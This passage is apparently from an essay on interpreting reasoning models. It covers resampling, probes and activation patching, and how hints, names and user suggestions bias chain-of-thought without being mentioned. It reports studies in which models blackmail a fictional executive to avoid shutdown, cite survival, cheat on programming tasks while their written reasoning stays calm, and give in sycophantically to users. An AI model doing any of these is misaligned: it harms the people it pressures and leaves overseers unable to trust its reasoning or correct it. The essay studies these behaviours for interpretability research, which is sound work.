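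In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues used resampling to study cases like this, along with models that blackmail people in a simulated workplace. The method comes from *Thought Anchors*, but they applied it mainly to decisions rather than mathematics.

### Taking the hint away

Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model answered each question 100 times with a professor's hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model gave the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

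They then took the first sentence of the reasoning, pasted it under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The prompt no longer mentioned the professor, so any extra preference for the hinted answer had to come from the pasted sentences.

The share of hinted answers rose as Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the reasoning, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model also didn't immediately backtrack, which it might have done if the pasted text had contained an obvious blunder. They call the bias subtle, diffuse and cumulative, and describe the result as "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had a hint.

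So neither a single pass nor a single sentence contains the explanation. If each of twenty sentences raised the share of hinted answers by 3 percentage points, together they would raise it by 60. But a test of any one sentence would probably miss its effect, because two sets of 100 runs can easily differ by 7 points by chance.

Other researchers have found more abrupt changes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled text from GPT-3.5 token by token and found single tokens that led to very different outcomes. Scalena and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer at a single sentence. These findings are compatible with a gradual bias. A solution can appear all at once when the model finishes a calculation, while a hint can influence every choice along the way.

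Names on résumés can have a similar effect. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man. The reasoning in such cases almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. For each of eight résumés, the researchers grouped sentences from many responses by meaning and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. It often rose by a few points after sentences like "But the question is whether to interview." On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in the chance of a "yes" between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, it suggests that a name can affect the decision by changing which ordinary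 considerations come up.

### Two routes from hint to answer

Pasting the reasoning under a prompt without the hint measures only the hint's influence through the reasoning text. In the original run, the hint stayed in the prompt, so it could also affect every later pass directly through attention, including the pass that produced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. Let x be the question and x_h the question with a hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

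direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when we add the hint but keep the reasoning written without it. The indirect effect is how much it changes when we leave out the hint but use the reasoning written with it. Suppose the probability is 10 percent with neither, 25 percent with only the hint, and 30 percent with only the reasoning written with the hint. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 20.

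With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models tested, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often about the same size. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag stated the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in some examples. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the indirect effect of the metadata tag was negative, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. How much of a hint's influence we can find in the text therefore depends on both the hint and the model.

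### Stated reasons that barely matter

In the blackmail scenario, adapted from an earlier test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have Alex wiped. In some responses the model threatens to expose the affair, and its reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such a sentence may not be the reason for the threat, even if it reads like one.

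Macar and colleagues collected 20 responses that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They first measured the importance of a sentence Sᵢ like this:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes when the original sentence is kept, and p(A′) is the distribution when the model replaces it with another sentence, Tᵢ. ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If there were only two outcomes and the blackmail rate fell from 60 to 40 percent, the divergence would be about 0.08 (using natural logarithms).

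By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. But a model often returns to an idea after someone removes it. If the plan to threaten Kyle disappears from sentence 30 but comes back in sentence 33, removing it once will seem to have had very little effect.

They therefore also measured resilience, which is how many removals an idea survives:

1. Regenerate the text from the sentence onward.
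2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, regenerate from that sentence and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, and typically disappeared after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

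Self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, this would be a drop of two to four percentage points from a 60 percent blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher.

The higher score for plans is harder to interpret. A response that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan for it, so keeping only continuations without such a plan automatically excludes most of the blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this selection would, if anything, have raised it. Adding sentences about survival also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues conclude only that sentences expressing a drive toward self-preservation had little influence, not that the models had no such drive.

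Backup parts, such as a second kidney, raised a similar difficulty for Craver and colleagues' test. In a language model, a removed part can also return. To test such a part, researchers have to keep it from returning and then check whether the outcome changes.

### Why a handwritten sentence may do nothing

A common way to test a model's reasoning is to insert a new sentence into it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. Some were handwritten, while others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the insertion point and inserted ones with the intended meaning.

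The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the models blackmailed someone or blew the whistle. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The paper also classifies how the models responded in the text right after each insertion.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
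|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and sampled sentences changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the large difference in final outcomes must have another cause, such as the model returning to its old plan later. In their slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that artificial sentences trigger error correction, in which the model treats them as "not me" or "not relevant".

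"Not me" can't refer to who wrote the sentence, because the same text gives the same internal states whether it was typed or generated. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same content in another style. Sampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. The sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responded to a particular idea about Kyle's passcode, while one handwritten insertion was just "Actually, I'm not sure about this". Even a sensible English sentence can therefore fall outside the normal range that Craver and colleagues require.

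Sampled text loses its advantage on mathematics problems, where the models ignored 32.3 percent of sampled insertions but only 9.2 percent of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

Models can also compensate for internal changes. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model made its continuations longer, with more comments on the reasoning itself but less information.

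### Causes that every continuation shares

Resampling compares continuations that differ in their text. It can't reveal the effect of an internal state that the prompt produces in all of them, because that state never varies.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a likely example from the same blackmail scenario. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with different emotions, then used the network's activity on those stories to find a vector for each emotion. In the scenario, activity along the "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

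This could be compatible with the finding about self-preservation. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" doesn't remove the emails about the shutdown, and the emails may be enough to produce the internal state that matters. But the two studies used different models, so this is only a possibility.

Adding the "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on a set of programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In some of these runs, the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone who had only the text would have no reason to suspect desperation.

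Even this internal cause isn't confined to one pass. In the full paper, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) find that the vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant at a given position in the text, not a lasting mood. Later passes can still track an emotion by attending to earlier positions. A complete account of the blackmail would need to explain both what activates the vector at one position and how that activity affects later passes.

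### Where does the hint act?

Resampling shows that the hinted reasoning makes the model more likely to choose B, but not what made "Wait" less probable at the points where the model might have reconsidered.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to read from the network's internal activity which answer a hint had favored, using only responses that didn't mention the hint. In one set of tests on Qwen3-8B, accuracy at the best layer was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning and 95 percent near the end, but in the middle it fell close to 25 percent, the level of guessing among four options.

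That seems odd if the hint biases the reasoning throughout. Perhaps the network doesn't have to carry the hint forward, because any pass can attend to it in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this in other models. They translated the outputs of attention layers into words and found hint-related words, such as "professor", near contrasts like "however" and at the start of numbered steps, where a hint could plausibly influence what comes next. But they first found where such words appeared and then looked for patterns around them, so the result doesn't show how often the hint matters at a "however". Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open whether the features their probes use have any causal role.

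Researchers could narrow this down with fairly little compute by running the network twice on a finished piece of reasoning, once with the hint in the prompt and once without. The reasoning would be identical both times, so any difference in the probability of "Wait" at a given position would be a direct effect of the hint. They could then trace the attention and features behind the largest differences. They would still need to resample to find out how much those differences affected the final answer.

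### Resampling and looking inside the same response

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, combined resampling with probes to study how models give in to a user's wrong suggestion. In each test, the user spent several turns describing a personal stake or some uncertainty, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko generated 20 continuations from each sentence boundary and trained classifiers on the network's activity at the same boundaries.

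The most detailed results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave in to the user's suggestion in 101 responses and didn't in 408. At least one sentence changed the share of correct continuations by 50 percentage points or more in 87 percent of the responses where the model gave in, but in only 13 percent of the correct ones. This looks very different from the gradual bias in *Thought Branches*. One possible reason is that the suggestion stayed in the prompt while Duszenko resampled, so it could influence every continuation.

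But "anchor" may be too strong a word for these sentences. Duszenko counted 1,462 sentences that each lowered the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points, or nearly three per response. Without recovering, the share can fall that far at most twice, so in many cases the model must have moved back toward the right answer.

The classifiers were 55 to 68 percent accurate at the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 73 to 78 percent at the anchor sentence. Duszenko takes this as evidence that agreement with the user builds up during the reasoning. To test whether the internal activity contains more information than the wording, Duszenko also trained a classifier on the text alone. For the Llama model, the internal classifier was far more accurate (92 percent against 77). For Falcon-H1R, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, the text classifier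 did better (76 percent against 67). Duszenko suggests that Falcon may store the relevant information in its recurrent memory, which the internal classifier didn't cover. For the two smaller Qwen models, the two classifiers differed little in accuracy.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested importance differently, by removing steps from correct mathematical reasoning for as long as the model could still reach the answer. With their best method, 18 to 31 percent of the steps were enough on average, excluding anything after the model had reached the answer. A classifier trained on the network's activity could tell important steps from removable ones at least 80 percent of the time, before the model had written any later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the same text, was right at most 60 percent of the time.

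They conclude that the activations contain more information than the tokens. This can't be literally true, because the text and the weights together determine the activations. A better reading is that the network has already computed something that is hard to infer from the words. The comparison with Gemini is also a little unfair, because only the classifier had training examples. But classifiers trained on weaker representations of the text also did worse.

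### Changing the state but not the words

Probes can find information that the network never uses, so researchers still need to change the internal states behind a sentence without changing the sentence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes such a test. The model follows a chain of two to six facts about made-up names and writes down each link. Researchers change one fact so that a step should come out differently, and record the network's activity at that step. They then insert this activity into the original run at one layer, leave the written step as it was, and check whether the final answer changes to match the altered fact.

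If it does, later passes are using the internal states behind the step. If it doesn't, later passes might, for example, be processing the written name again through lower layers or looking up the fact again in the prompt.

Where the change is made limits what such a test can show. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) replaces the network's activity on the prompt, then generates a whole new response to see whether it follows an instruction that the earlier response violated. This can detect a difference already present when the network read the prompt, "but not computation inside the trace". Attribution graphs are also limited, because each explains a single token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to selected tokens and builds graphs for whole sentences, but someone still has to choose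 which tokens to trace.

Resampling can help with that decision, though it takes a lot of compute. Testing every sentence of a 100-sentence response with 100 continuations each requires 10,000 continuations. Researchers can then focus their internal analysis on the sentences that matter most. This works well if a few sentences have large effects. For a bias spread across the response, they would need to compare many small choices instead.

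### Which experiment fits which question?

To explain a drift over many turns, researchers can keep the latest request the same and change the earlier turns, as Sinha and colleagues did when they planted wrong totals in a model's history. They also need to trace the order of influence. In turn 12, a model might repeat a mistake that it had copied into its turn 7 summary from a file it read in turn 2. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that existing attribution methods treat the context as one flat input, which would hide a chain like this.

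A model's decision to call a tool and the result the tool returns need separate tests. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) suppresses or injects an internal signal for a decision such as calling a tool, then examines how the later reasoning changes. Testing the result's effect would require keeping the call the same and replacing what the tool returned.

The table applies these methods to five questions. In every row, the weights and sampling settings stay the same.

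| Question | What to hold fixed | What to vary | Where the mechanism begins | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this token? | The whole prefix | Features and attention inside the network | The prefix | The token's probability, or the sampler's choice |
| Why this answer? | The question and the reasoning before the sentence being tested | That sentence, using text the model could have written, then the internal states behind it | The question, including any hint | The point where the answer settles |
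| Why this decision? | The scenario and the reasoning before the idea being tested | The idea, wherever it returns, and internal states that all continuations share | The scenario | The action, such as sending a threat |
| Why did behavior drift over many turns? | The latest request | Earlier turns, by correcting, removing or replacing them | The earliest turn whose change affects the later behavior | The turn where the changed behavior appears |
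| Why did a task with tools fail? | The task and everything before the tool call | The decision to call the tool and, separately, the result it returns | The task, plus whatever outside the model produced the result | The failed action or wrong report |
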